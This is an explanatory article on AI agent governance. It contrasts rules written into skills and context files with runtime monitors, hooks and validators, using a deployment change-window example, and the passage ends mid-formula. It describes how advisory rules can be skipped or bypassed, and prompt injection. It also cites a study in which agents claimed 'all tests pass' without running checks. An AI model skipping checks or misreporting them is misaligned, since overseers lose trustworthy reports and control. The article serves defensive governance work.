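# Governance by design and governance by interception in AI systems

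## What do "governance by design" and "governance by interception" mean?

Governance by design and governance by interception are two ways of keeping an AI agent within an organisation's rules. In governance by design, the organisation puts its rules into the information the agent uses to plan, so that the agent can take them into account before it acts. In governance by interception, a separate component, called a monitor, checks each action just before the agent carries it out and either allows or blocks it. Other names for the monitor include policy engine, guard and reference monitor. Most working systems use both approaches, and much of the disagreement between their advocates is about how far each can be relied on.

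An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to finish a task. Ordinary workflow software also carries out sequences of actions, but a programmer fixes their order beforehand. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent's model decides the actions, their order and their number during the task, and that two runs of the same task can differ. The agent affects the world through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as query a database, send an email or start a deployment. An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far on a task.

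A constraint is a rule about what the agent may do. Many constraints concern one action at a time, such as a ban on deleting customer records. Others depend on the sequence of actions. For example, reading a confidential database and emailing an outside address may each be fine alone, but sending the email after reading the database may be a leak.

Suppose a company runs an agent that deploys software. At 18:30 UTC on a weekday, an engineer asks it to deploy a new version of the payments service. The company allows changes to the live service only during its change window, which is weekdays from 09:00 to 16:00 UTC. The agent has the tools it needs, the new version has passed its tests, and the engineer is authorized to ask, so the only problem is the time. The company could put the rule about the window in several places, with quite different effects.

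### Where the phrase comes from

*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), by Gal Bakal of Yahoo, pairs the two phrases. Governance is only part of the paper's subject, which is how a company can give its agents the knowledge its engineers pick up over years, such as deployment procedures, compliance policies and who owns which service. Each unit of that knowledge is a skill, a package of instructions, tool references and rules that an agent loads when a task calls for it. One part of the skill holds what Bakal calls governance constraints, which can specify the role an agent must hold, the step at which a human must approve, or the hours in which the action may run. The paper's sample skill for deploying a service includes the change window from the example above.

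Bakal describes writing such rules into the skill as "governance by design, not governance by interception", and gives two reasons for doing it. First, an agent that is given the constraint before it tries an action will waste less computation on attempts that would be refused. Second, if the preferred route needs a permission that the agent lacks, the agent can pick another route at the start, when changing course takes little work.

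Both reasons for governance by design are about efficiency and the quality of plans. They hold even if an agent sometimes breaks rules it knows, as long as something else enforces those rules.

The slogan against interception in Bakal's paper is stronger than Bakal's position, which is that an external policy engine shouldn't be the only thing enforcing the rules. In the sentence just before the slogan, Bakal contrasts rules that the skill declares with rules "enforced by an external policy engine alone", and a later passage on design principles makes the same qualification with "solely". The design also includes a fair amount of interception. Skills carry validators, which are fixed scripts that check conditions before, during or after an action. The sample deployment skill has one that checks the change window, and Bakal lists Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, among the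 ways to write a validator. Someone who read only the slogan might think Bakal advises dropping the monitor, when the advice is to tell the agent the rules as well.

### Three questions in one pair

The distinction between governance by design and governance by interception combines three separate questions about a constraint: when it takes effect, where it sits, and whether it is advisory or binding. The two are therefore not ends of a single scale, although the phrases sound that way.

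A constraint can take effect at design time, before any task begins, when someone decides which tools and credentials the agent will have. It can take effect during planning, when the model reads the rule and chooses its steps accordingly. It can also take effect at execution, between the agent's proposed tool call and its result. Audits come later, after the action has run. People write a monitor's rules in advance too, so the date a rule was written is a poor guide to when it takes effect.

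A constraint sits inside the agent if it works through the model's own reading and judgement or through checks in the agent's own code, and outside if another component applies it whatever the model decides. Kaptein and colleagues draw the line in terms of authority. Many developers build in output filters or self-critique steps that run as part of the agent's own process. An agent that can write and run code could in principle write code to bypass them. Even where that is unlikely, nobody can update or audit these checks independently of the agent, so Kaptein and colleagues class them as self-regulation rather than governance.

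Constraints also differ in force. An advisory constraint makes a forbidden action less likely, while a binding one prevents it from running. *Steering Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's guide for users of its coding agent, says that Claude will follow a written prohibition most of the time but can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, under pressure, or when a file it reads contains planted instructions (an attack known as prompt injection). For anything that must not happen, the guide tells users to rely on permissions and on hooks, which are handlers that the software around the model triggers at fixed events. A hook triggered just before a tool call, for example, can inspect the call and block it.

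The answers to these questions are independent, or nearly so. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) uses a related scheme to sort constraints by how explicit they are, when they arise and how strongly they bind. It treats these as conceptually distinct features that can occur in different combinations. Its "hard" constraints are conditions the system must satisfy, while its "soft" ones allow exceptions or discretion.

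Whether a rule is hard is separate from whether it is binding or advisory. Hardness depends on how the organisation intends the rule, while whether it binds depends on the mechanism used to apply it. For example, a company may intend a change window as a hard rule but state it only in a prompt, which is an advisory mechanism.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this situation the "Pretty Please" region. It covers policies that are concretely defined and could be checked deterministically, but that developers only ask the model to follow. The paper objects to treating a description of the rules as enforcement, but not to giving the model that description, which can help it choose suitable plans.

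Developers often ask a model to follow a constraint without checking that it did. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined the constraints that programs place on their calls to language models. Code enforced 78% of the 5,017 implemented constraints. In the prompt phase, however, the program only asked the model to comply with 67% of the constraints and never verified that it had. Some of those would have been hard to verify. But 268 of the constraints stated only in a prompt, across 27 systems, were syntactic, such as a limit on the length of a list or an exact set of allowed names, and code could easily have checked all of them.

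Prompt-only constraints made up 20.5% of the total at call sites that the study classed as decision-relevant and 22.1% at the rest, so developers were hardly more careful where more depended on the answer. These figures include constraints on things like the format of a reply, so they don't measure the share of spending limits or privacy rules that appear only in a prompt. They do show that developers often leave rules that code could check as instructions to the model.

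### Eight mechanisms on the three axes

The table places eight common mechanisms by when they take effect, where they sit and what force they have.

| Mechanism | When it takes effect | Where it sits | Advisory or binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that the model receives with every task | Planning | Inside | Advisory |
| Skill: instructions that the agent loads for one kind of task | Planning | Inside | Advisory, unless outside software runs its validators and stops the action when one fails |
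| Trained disposition: a tendency that the model acquired in training, such as declining certain requests | Planning | Inside | Advisory |
| Access permissions: the accounts, data and tools open to the agent | Design, with refusals at execution | Outside | Binding |
| Sandbox: a closed-off computing environment in which the agent runs | Design, with refusals at execution | Outside | Binding |
| Tool-call check: a monitor's test of each proposed call | Execution | Outside | Binding |
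| Human approval: a person's yes or no to a proposed action | Execution | Outside | Binding, if the action waits for the answer |
| Log audit: a review of what the agent did | After execution | Outside | Neither |

The system prompt, the skill and the trained disposition are governance by design in roughly Bakal's sense, and the tool-call check is interception. Access permissions and sandboxes fit neither label well. The organisation sets them up before the task begins, as it does a prompt, but like a monitor they apply whatever the agent plans, even if it doesn't know about them. For example, if the deployment agent has no credentials for the live payments system, it cannot deploy there at any hour, even if its instructions don't explain why.

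Kaptein and colleagues count access control as genuine enforcement, but they note that most implementations grant or withhold a permission without regard to what the agent did earlier in the task. An agent with permission both to read the database and to send email can leak the data, and the permission system cannot distinguish harmless uses of that pair from harmful ones. Permissions are therefore a coarse way to enforce path-dependent rules, since they can only remove the email tool altogether or leave it in place.

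Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, sorts the same mechanisms differently, into design-time, runtime and assurance layers beneath a layer of general objectives. The design-time layer includes sandbox design, the choice of which tools to expose, boundaries on prompts, and least-privilege scoping (giving the agent only the access its task requires). The runtime layer includes policy checks and approval gates, and the assurance layer includes audits. This works as a way to sort mechanisms by time, but it groups the sandbox, which restricts what the agent can do, with boundaries on prompts, which may not.

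A single rule can also belong to two layers at once. In Koch's worked example, a procurement agent may access only the systems it needs for procurement. Koch implements this rule through narrow credentials at design time and through an authorisation check on particular tools and actions at runtime.

The misfit matters because permissions and sandboxes are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users configure the agent's scope, meaning the directories, interfaces or network ranges it can reach. Fifteen have a person approve individual operations, and fourteen let users write policies. Neither "design" nor "interception" describes scope configuration, the most common of these mechanisms.

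The written policies are mostly files in ordinary language, and Wang and colleagues observe that their enforcement depends on the model's own compliance. These files therefore belong in the same category as the system prompt, even though a user who writes "never touch the production database" in one may well believe that the model is now blocked from doing so.

Some of the other entries in the table need a qualification. "Binding" means that a check's verdict is enforced, whether or not it is right. With Anthropic's hooks, for example, the surrounding software triggers a hook every time the chosen event occurs, but the hook itself may be a fixed command or another call to a model. In the second case, the check is still outside the agent and binding on it, but it depends on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong.

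Human approval is binding only if the system holds the action until somebody answers. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for checks around an agent's actions, cancels the action if no ruling arrives in time. The system also needs a rule for when to seek approval. Kaptein and colleagues argue that asking a person is an action a governance mechanism can invoke, and that most of the work is deciding when to ask and what to show the person. A reviewer who has to read a long context under time pressure may approve the action without much thought, in which case holding it has not made it safer.

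Log audit is in the table because many organisations count it as governance. It cannot prevent the violations it finds, as Besanson stresses, but its findings may lead someone to change a permission or rewrite a skill. A trained disposition resembles a system prompt on all three axes but is much harder for the deploying company to alter. The company can edit a prompt in a minute, but to change a disposition it has to retrain the model or choose another one. That makes dispositions impractical for rules as local as the hours when a payments service may be changed.

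### What "inside the system" means

In this literature, "inside" means different things, sometimes opposite ones. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that governance has to move inside the AI application. It recommends separating the execution of decisions (inference, retrieval, tool calls) from authority over them, and placing that authority in a "control plane", a distinct layer that evaluates policy while the agent runs and can pause, redirect or constrain it. The article explicitly rejects the interpretation a reader of Bakal might expect, that governance inside the application means rules in the agent's instructions.

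On the axes above, this mechanism is binding and outside the agent. The article can call it "inside" because it treats the whole application as the system, and the agent is one part of that. The "outside" governance it argues against is review boards, policy documents and after-the-fact audits.

*Governing AI that actually listens*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, uses the term in yet another way. An organisation gives its AI system a set of executable rules that travels with it, and when the system is about to act, these rules allow the action, block it or refer it to a person. In an insulin-delivery system, one of the article's examples, the rules might suppress a risky dose and alert the clinician. The article places that decision inside the deployed agent, but the rules can block the dose, which an instruction in a prompt cannot do.

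SARC consists largely of interception, although Besanson calls it a "governance-by-architecture" framework, which could be mistaken for a synonym of Bakal's "governance by design". It has a gate before each action, a monitor during it, an auditor after it, and a router that sends some cases to a human. Besanson distinguishes constraints that people attach to artifacts, such as the prompt, the output or the operator's screen, from constraints that they attach to execution. By that test, the text of a skill is an artifact, while a validator that software runs before the deploy call is part of execution, although both may come in the same package.

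Because there is so little agreement on what these terms mean, the safest way to classify a proposal is to ask whether the action would still run if the model decided to take it despite the constraint. If it would, the constraint is advisory, regardless of its label.

### Two older forms of the question

Companies faced a version of this choice before they had agents. Business process management is the discipline of modelling how work passes through an organisation. By 2007, after a series of large corporate scandals and as regulators asked more of companies, researchers in the field were looking for ways to build control requirements into process models. The alternative was to detect breaches afterwards. When a company buys goods, for example, compliance by design puts an approval step before the payment step in the model, while detection means searching the records for payments that nobody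 approved.

This use of "by design" resembles Bakal's, but the phrase could imply a stronger guarantee in Bakal's setting. When workflow software ran the process model, the model determined which steps were available, so staff using the software could reach the payment step only through the approval. A skill describes the approved route to an agent but does not block other routes the agent may have.

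The second precedent comes from multi-agent systems research on electronic institutions, which are online environments, such as marketplaces, where software agents from many developers interact under common rules. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* ("where there is law, there is sanction"), a 2007 paper by Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, compares two ways to make such rules effective. Regimentation makes violations impossible, while enforcement leaves them possible and has the institution detect and sanction them. In the paper's chess example, a program that accepts only legal moves regiments the rules. In a live match, a player can move a rook like a bishop, and a referee has to notice and order the move back.

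They expect most institutions to mix the two, and they put the mixture in a short formula. If *S* is the set of rules, then

Implement(*S*) = Enforce(*S* \ Regiment(*S*)).

The institution makes some rules impossible to break and enforces the rest. Enforcement requires more rules about who must check for violations and what must follow one, and the institution must implement those too.

Grossi and colleagues also give two reasons why an institution might not regiment everything. The first is that regimentation can be too burdensome. A courier who had to wait while each recipient opened the parcel and confirmed its condition would never complete a damaged delivery, but would be very slow. The second is that violations can be useful, since an agent may sometimes have good reason to break a rule and accept the sanction.

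The older distinction between regimentation and enforcement does not match the one between design and interception. Grossi and colleagues' example of full regimentation is the "governor" in a platform called AMELI, a component that accompanies each agent, filters its activity and lets only allowed actions take place. In present-day terms, the governor is a monitor that intercepts actions. Interception may sound reactive, but here it is a form of regimentation because it makes violations impossible. What Grossi and colleagues call enforcement is closer to a log audit with penalties.

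Grossi and colleagues' pair does not include governance by design, because they assume that outside developers build the agents that enter an electronic institution. The institution has no access to the agents' internal states, so it cannot adjust their goals to suit its rules. The closest thing in the paper is a type of agent that can reason about norms. Grossi and colleagues are wary of it because it may weigh a sanction against its goal and break the rule whenever the goal matters more. They think that sanctions work better if the agent's developers have also given it a preference for complying.

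Unlike those institutions, a company that deploys its own language-model agent writes much of the text that the agent plans with. It can include the change window in that text before the agent makes its first tool call.

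## How are constraints built into an agent's knowledge and planning?

A company that wants its deployment agent to plan around the change window can write that rule into text the agent reads, or arrange the agent's available steps so that they lead away from forbidden plans. The model's developer can also train it to behave in certain ways regardless of what text it reads later.

### Rules in files the agent always reads

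Coding agents usually load a context file, a text document of standing instructions stored with a project's code. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex looks for AGENTS.md. The file enters the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can work from at once, at the start of each session.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public repositories and labelled a random sample of 332 by topic. About 76% of the sample had instructions on testing and 68% described the software's architecture, but only 14.8% covered security. Bakal cites the study as showing that 14.5% of context files specify governance or security constraints. The small difference may come from an earlier version of the study. The bigger problem is that Bakal describes the figure as a measure of governance or security constraints,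 when the study counted files that covered security as a topic.

None of the study's 16 categories is governance. Its security category is about the software that the agent works on, and the example given describes how a program keeps its users' workspaces apart, which doesn't restrict the agent. Some rules that do restrict the agent, such as running the quality checks before pushing code, fall under "development process", a category present in 65.1% of files. Bakal also applies the figure to skills, which the study didn't examine.

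*ActPlane* (2026) estimates more directly how many rules these files hold. It used language models to split 84 context files from 64 popular repositories into 2,116 statements, and classed 64% of them as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 12,110 instruction files for the Cursor code editor, in which only about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. Most of the rules developers write for their agents are about how to build, test and commit code.

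Written rules can change what an agent produces. In one repository that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues followed, the share of AI-written lines with the wrong indentation fell from 61% to 11% after the developers added a rule about it. In a second repository it fell from 20% to 8%, though two cases aren't enough to establish that the rule was the cause.

Context files also tend to grow. The median edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were under 15 words for all three tools in the study. Every added rule takes up space in every session, even when it is irrelevant. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* recommends keeping the file under 200 lines and moving material that the agent needs only sometimes into skills. The permitted hours for changing a payments service, for example, would belong in a skill.

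### The seven parts of a skill

Bakal's skills build on Agent Skills, an open standard that Anthropic published in December 2025. The standard requires only a name, a description and a body of instructions. Bakal specifies seven components and illustrates them with a skill called "Deploy Microservice" (a microservice is a small program that runs as part of a larger system).

| Component | What it holds | In the deployment skill |
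|---|---|---|
| Intent declaration | The task, and when the skill applies | Deploy a service from the company's catalogue to the live system when someone asks |
| Procedural knowledge | Steps to follow and mistakes to avoid | Check the service, its tests and the change calendar, then release in stages |
| Tool bindings | The tools to call | Seven tools, including the service catalogue, the change calendar and the deployment system |
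| Organizational metadata | Ownership, environment and dependencies | The owning team and the services that depend on this one |
| Governance constraints | Permissions, approvals and limits | Deployer role; human approval for Tier-1 (critical) services; weekdays 09:00–16:00 UTC; one service only |
| Continuation paths | What to do next | Verify after success, roll back after failure, escalate to the team lead if the agent lacks permission |
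| Validators | Scripts that check conditions | Two scripts before the release, two after it and one throughout |

The staged release is a canary release. The agent first sends 5% of traffic to the new version and watches the error rate and response time for ten minutes. If either crosses a threshold, the agent uses the rollback skill. Otherwise it moves all traffic to the new version.

The change window appears in four of the seven components. The procedure has the agent consult the change calendar and abort if the window is closed, the tool bindings name the tool for consulting it, the governance constraints give the hours, and a validator checks the window again. This repetition gives the agent several chances to notice the rule, but the company has to maintain it in more than one place. If the company extended the window to 17:00 in its calendar but did not update the skill, an agent that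 relied on the hours in the skill would refuse a permitted release at 16:30.

Bakal found a version of this problem at Yahoo. Engineers there installed the skills once and often kept using old copies, and the system didn't automatically check for newer versions. An agent with an outdated skill gives outdated guidance just as confidently, and the engineer has no sign that anything has changed.

### How a skill reaches the agent

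Under the Agent Skills standard, an agent saves space in its context window by first loading only each skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). When a task matches a description, the agent reads that skill's full instructions, which the standard recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens other files in the skill's package only when it needs them.

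Claude usually decides for itself whether a skill matches the task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that Claude opens a skill's main file if it judges the skill relevant. The change window is in the body of the deployment skill, so until the agent opens that file, it may know that the company has a deployment skill but not that the company restricts deployment hours.

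Selecting the right skill is part of governance because a rule that the agent never loads can't affect its plan. The plan may still look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the rule. At Yahoo, when an engineer asked about a build system, the assistant sometimes selected another team's generic skill instead of the one for the engineer's own repository. Some engineers also reported that the assistant searched the company's documents first, even when a skill had the answer.

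Agents can be very poor at finding rules that nothing points them to. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a study by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. Without a reminder, agents opened the separate policy file in 12 of 347 runs. Agents should find rules in skills more often, since the model sees skill descriptions from the start, but a company may not want its most important rules to depend on the model matching a task to a description. Anthropic recommends putting "never do X" rules in the context file, which loads every time.

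Bakal's design adds a stage called the activation policy before the match. The company keeps its skills in a searchable registry, and the policy determines which of them an agent can use at a given moment. This can depend on the agent's identity, the environment, the time of day and whether an incident is under way. An agent in a development environment might have many experimental skills, while one working on the live system would have a few that people had vetted.

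Since the policy can depend on the time of day, a company could withhold the deployment skill outside the change window. Withholding only the skill could make things worse, however. Bakal notes that when no skill fits a task, the agent falls back on its general reasoning and loses the governance a skill would have supplied. At 18:30, an agent that still had deployment tools would have no instructions about the window, the canary release or the approval for critical services, so the company would have to withhold the tools as well.

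Yahoo tried out its activation policy as a way to find skills, not to restrict them in this way. The policy loaded a skill when an engineer's question contained certain keywords, or when an error message the engineer had pasted in matched a known pattern. Yahoo's experience therefore provides little evidence about using an activation policy to limit what agents can do.

### Limiting the next step

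A company can also build constraints into the structure of an agent's plans. Each skill's continuation paths list the skills that should follow it, and these links form a graph that Bakal calls the knowledge topology. An agent with a larger goal, such as releasing version 2.3.1 of the payments service, can assemble a plan by following the links. For common jobs, the company can lay out the whole chain of skills in advance.

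The links influence a plan by supplying an approved next step. If the canary release causes errors, the failure path leads to the rollback skill, so the agent doesn't have to invent a response. Bakal argues that this makes agents less likely to improvise actions outside the company's procedures. But someone has to maintain the links. If a colleague renames the rollback skill and forgets to update the deployment skill, the agent won't find the rollback skill when a release fails. Bakal recommends automatic checks for missing targets, loops and conflicting links whenever someone edits a skill.

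How firmly the paths limit the agent depends on which part of the system uses them. If only the model reads them, they are advisory, and the agent can still call any tool it has.

Bakal makes one part of the structure binding. Each skill's author declares its scope, the resources it may read, write, create or delete. The runtime (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls) enforces this scope by interception, rejecting any call outside it. For example, a skill for replacing database passwords could write to the company's store of secrets but couldn't read or change application data, even if the agent had permission to do so for other tasks.

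A company can't count on every agent product to enforce scope in the same way. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) described the Agent Skills standard as "quite heavily under-specified". The standard has a field for the tools a skill may use, but the field is marked experimental and support for it may vary between agents. If a company moves a skill to a new product, the skill's written limits might therefore no longer be enforced.

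Enforcing scope does not enforce the order of steps. The deployment skill needs two separate tools, one for the canary release and one for promotion to full traffic. An agent that skipped the canary and called the promotion tool would still be using only tools on the skill's list. The skill's instructions warn against this, but judging by their names, none of its five validators checks that a canary release came first. The rule is advisory unless the deployment system itself blocks promotion without a canary release.

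### The request at 18:30

Suppose the agent loads the skill when the engineer asks for the payments release at 18:30. Before touching the deployment system, it has the deployment hours, the approval rule, the one-service limit and the staged procedure in its context window. It may need one tool call to learn the time, since a model has no clock of its own, and then it can tell that deployment hours ended two and a half hours ago.

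The skill's instruction for this case is to abort. The agent can tell the engineer straight away that the next window opens at 09:00 UTC on the following weekday. That evening, it can also confirm that the service is in the catalogue and that the new version has passed its tests. If payments is a Tier-1 service, the agent can ask for human approval then too, so that waiting for it doesn't cause a further delay in the morning.

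None of the sample skill's seven tools can schedule the release for 09:00, which would be the obvious next step, and none of its continuation paths covers a closed window. The agent could schedule the release only if the company had given it another skill or tool to do so.

Escalation is a little easier. Under the skill, an agent that lacks permission goes to the team lead. An agent might reasonably do the same when the window is closed, although the skill doesn't include that instruction. A skill author who expected evening requests could add a fourth path, from "window closed" to a scheduling skill. Bakal's claim that an informed agent can choose another route holds only if another route exists and the agent can find it.

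Thinking ahead saves the agent little work here. The procedure puts the calendar check third, after two quick lookups, so even an agent that just followed the steps would stop early. Thinking ahead would save much more on a longer task, such as writing and testing a change before deploying it. If the agent knew the window at the start, it could tell the engineer that the release would have to wait, and the engineer could decide whether the change was still worth making that evening.

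### Rules in the model's training

Training puts a tendency into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. In one common method, the developer collects examples of the behaviour it wants and adjusts the weights to make similar output more likely. In another, people or other models score the model's output, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring output more likely. If the examples or scores favour asking a person before an irreversible action, the model becomes more likely to plan that step in new tasks, even when its context window contains no rule about it.

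Bakal points out that further training on public data can't teach a model an organisation's private rules. But training does make a model inclined to follow instructions, and the step that has the agent abort outside the change window depends on that inclination. How reliably models follow such instructions in practice is an empirical question.

### What makes a validator run?

Validators are meant to add something firmer. They are ordinary scripts, so the same conditions always produce the same verdict, and a company can test them separately from the agent. Bakal describes three kinds:

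- Pre-execution validators check conditions before the agent acts. The deployment skill has one for the change window and one that confirms the tests have passed.
- Post-execution validators check the result. The skill has one for the health of the new version and one that confirms a rollback is possible.
- Invariant validators watch a condition for as long as the action lasts. The skill has one that monitors whether the deployment is affecting more than the single service it may change.

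Validators resemble design because the skill's author writes them in advance and packages them with the instructions, but they resemble interception because they run checks at run time. One way to classify a validator is by what starts its script. If the model controls whether the script runs, the validator is advisory, however strict its code is.

Bakal calls validators an "executable guarantee", but the general description of them doesn't specify what starts them. In the account of Yahoo, though, a validator is a check that the agent runs before declaring a task complete. Anthropic similarly describes the code in a skill as something for Claude to run "at its discretion". In both cases the agent could skip the check, by oversight or because it judged the check unnecessary, or report a check it never ran. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that some agents in the study by Yang, He and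 Zhou wrote "all tests pass" without having run a matching check.

In Claude Code, an instruction can work almost like an automatic check. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that if a project has a skill named "verify", Claude Code's built-in instructions tell Claude to run it right before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. The user doesn't have to remember to request it, but the check still depends on Claude following the instruction, which it won't receive if someone has switched off the built-in guidance on commits.

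A validator is binding only if something other than the model starts it, such as a hook in Claude Code. With Anthropic's plugins, a company can install the hook and the skill as one package, so the check stays with the instructions. The hook runs even if Claude never opens the skill, which protects against the selection failures described earlier.

The same change-window script could be advisory in one company and binding in another. If the agent is supposed to run the script as a step in a procedure, it may skip that step. If a hook runs the script before every call to the deployment tool and blocks the call when the script fails, the agent can't use that tool to deploy outside the window.

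The three kinds of validator also differ in what they can prevent. A post-execution validator can find a broken release and prompt a rollback, but customers may already have seen the errors. An invariant validator needs a process that runs alongside the action, because an agent can't monitor anything while it waits for a tool to finish.

A pre-execution validator can miss a violation that occurs later in the action. Suppose the agent starts a release at 15:55, while the release window is open, so the check passes. After ten minutes of monitoring, the agent moves all traffic to the new version at 16:05, outside the window. The skill's one invariant validator checks for effects on other services, not the time. An agent that had read the hours and the procedure could have foreseen this and waited until morning, so here the written rule can help the agent avoid a violation that the script would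 miss.

Bakal claims that when an agent chains several skills together, the workflow inherits all their validators, and compares this to type safety in programming, where a language checks that the parts of a program fit together. The comparison is too generous because type checking examines the connections between parts, while the validators check each skill separately. They can therefore miss a breach of a path-dependent rule, such as a leak in which one skill reads confidential data and another emails it.

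### The governance gradient

Bakal uses validators, scripts that check governance requirements, to decide how much human oversight a skill needs. The "governance gradient" runs from skills that an agent can use alone to skills that need a person's approval. A skill's position depends largely on its validator coverage, the proportion of its governance requirements that the scripts can verify. The agent can act alone when coverage is full, but people review whatever the scripts can't check when it is partial and oversee everything when there is none.

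Besides coverage, Bakal considers the skill's permissions, the environment, the sensitivity of the data, the importance of the service and the skill's past record. Formatting code can be fully autonomous, while an irreversible change to a live system needs approval. A new skill might start under close supervision and gain autonomy as it builds a record without incidents, much as a new engineer would.

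The deployment skill has four governance constraints. Judging by their names, its validators check two of them, the change window and the single-service limit. No script is listed for the other two, the deployer role and Tier-1 approval, so the skill belongs somewhere in the middle of the gradient. The company could easily add a script that checks the agent's role, and Bakal's second sample skill, for responding to incidents, includes one. A script could also confirm that somebody had approved a Tier-1 release, but it couldn't replace that person's judgement.

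The gradient gives a governance team a practical way to make progress, since each new validator reduces how much people have to review. But this depends on the validators running. If the agent starts them itself, a company that reaches full coverage and then removes its human reviewers relies on the agent's cooperation for every check. Coverage also includes only the requirements that someone has written down. Bakal acknowledges that some decisions, such as those involving ethical questions or new kinds of risk, may not be reducible to scripts.

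### The evidence from Yahoo

Bakal reports on a trial of the scheme at Yahoo, which has about 2,000 engineers. The team wrote 87 skills, 79 for the whole organisation and eight for particular teams. Most covered infrastructure work, such as deployment, cloud security and incident response. By the survey in May 2026, the skills had 238 active installations.

Validators were the least complete part. Many skills had none, and the team relied more on reviewing the skills. Every change had to pass a review with 24 criteria, and any skill that created a cloud resource had to link to another skill that applied the company's security settings. Reviewers could confirm that the link was in the text, but this didn't ensure an agent would follow it.

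Sixty-seven engineers answered the survey, of whom 40 were active users. The active users estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 3.6 hours. About 8%, or roughly three respondents, reported saving ten hours or more, and they account for over a quarter of the total.

The survey has other weaknesses, most of which Bakal discusses. It had no control group, and the people who built the system also designed the questions. Twenty-one of the 40 active users belonged to the team that maintained the skills, although their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the other 19. During the same period, half of the active users received a more capable model, which may explain some of the time saved, and about a third had recently started work on an unfamiliar codebase.

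Only one question dealt directly with following rules, and 66 percent of those who answered it agreed that the skills helped them comply with Yahoo's security, cost and other policies on the first try. This is encouraging, but it reflects the engineers' impressions, and an engineer who didn't know about a policy might not notice that the agent had broken it.

Bakal does not report how many policy violations or blocked actions occurred, with or without the skills. The Yahoo trial also did not measure the two advantages that Bakal claims for governance by design. Its survey did not cover how much computation agents spent on failed attempts, or how often an agent changed its plan because of a constraint it had read. Yahoo logs which skills agents load, but Bakal leaves the analysis of those logs to later work. The logs could show how often a rule reached an agent's context window, but finding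 out whether the agent followed the rule would also require examining its actions.

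## How does a monitor check an action before it runs?

Rules in skills and context files leave the final decision to the agent, while a monitor takes that decision away from the agent for the actions it covers. Computer scientists worked out the basic idea more than fifty years ago, along with three requirements that are still useful for judging monitors.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for letting people with different security clearances safely share US Air Force computers. The panel worried most about users with legitimate accounts who could write their own programs, since a malicious user could look for ways around the controls from the inside. A company's AI agent also holds real credentials and can often write code, and a mistake or a planted instruction can lead it to misuse both.

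The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a list of what the user behind the program may do. The list can be a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for any implementation:

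- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates this with being capable of proof.

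In one Honeywell system of the time, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the operating system, which also did work on the user's behalf, mostly ran with that restriction switched off, so the system didn't always invoke the check. Even if the operating system counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Several teams had already broken into it.

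Anderson thought a narrower system could be reasonably safe even on existing machines, provided users could only submit queries and couldn't write programs. Similarly, an agent that can call only seven fixed tools is much easier to monitor than one that can run any command.

Anderson also warned that a system has little chance of becoming secure if its builders add security afterwards. This is an argument for design, but in a different sense from Bakal's. Here, design means building the machine so that every request must pass through the monitor, and the user doesn't need to know the rules.

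### What the monitor knows about an action

Anderson's table lists the operations a user may perform, but a path-dependent rule also requires a record of earlier actions. Kaptein and colleagues add that record in a formal model for governing a company's agents. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan also list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company that develops this kind of monitor, and the paper uses Kyvvu's product as its example.

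In the model, each step on an agent's execution path has a type, an input and an output. The step may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or other external system, or a handover to another agent. When the agent proposes its next action, the monitor can check the type and the input but not the output, because the action hasn't run yet.

Kaptein and colleagues write each policy as a function of four inputs:

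π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

*A* is the agent, including registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class. *P* is the path so far, and *s* is the proposed action. Σ is a shared record of facts about all the organisation's agents. A bank might need Σ to keep its advisory work separate from its trading, because an agent on one side could get restricted information from an agent on the other without either agent breaking a rule on its own. The result is meant to be the probability that running the action would violate the policy.

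A component called the Policy Engine evaluates the policies and decides what happens to the action. It keeps a short summary of each task, including the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. Some paths run to thousands of steps, so rereading the whole path before each action would be slow. Updating the summary takes very little work, and the summary is enough to evaluate all eight of the paper's example policies.

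### A worked score

Suppose an agent has taken 20 of the 100 steps allowed for a task. It has read a document rated 3 out of 5 for sensitivity, and it now proposes to email a report to an outside address.

The data-exfiltration policy divides the highest sensitivity so far by the maximum, which gives 3/5 = 0.6. The step-limit policy divides the number of steps by the limit, which gives 20/100 = 0.2. The engine combines the scores of all policies with the formula

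v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ)

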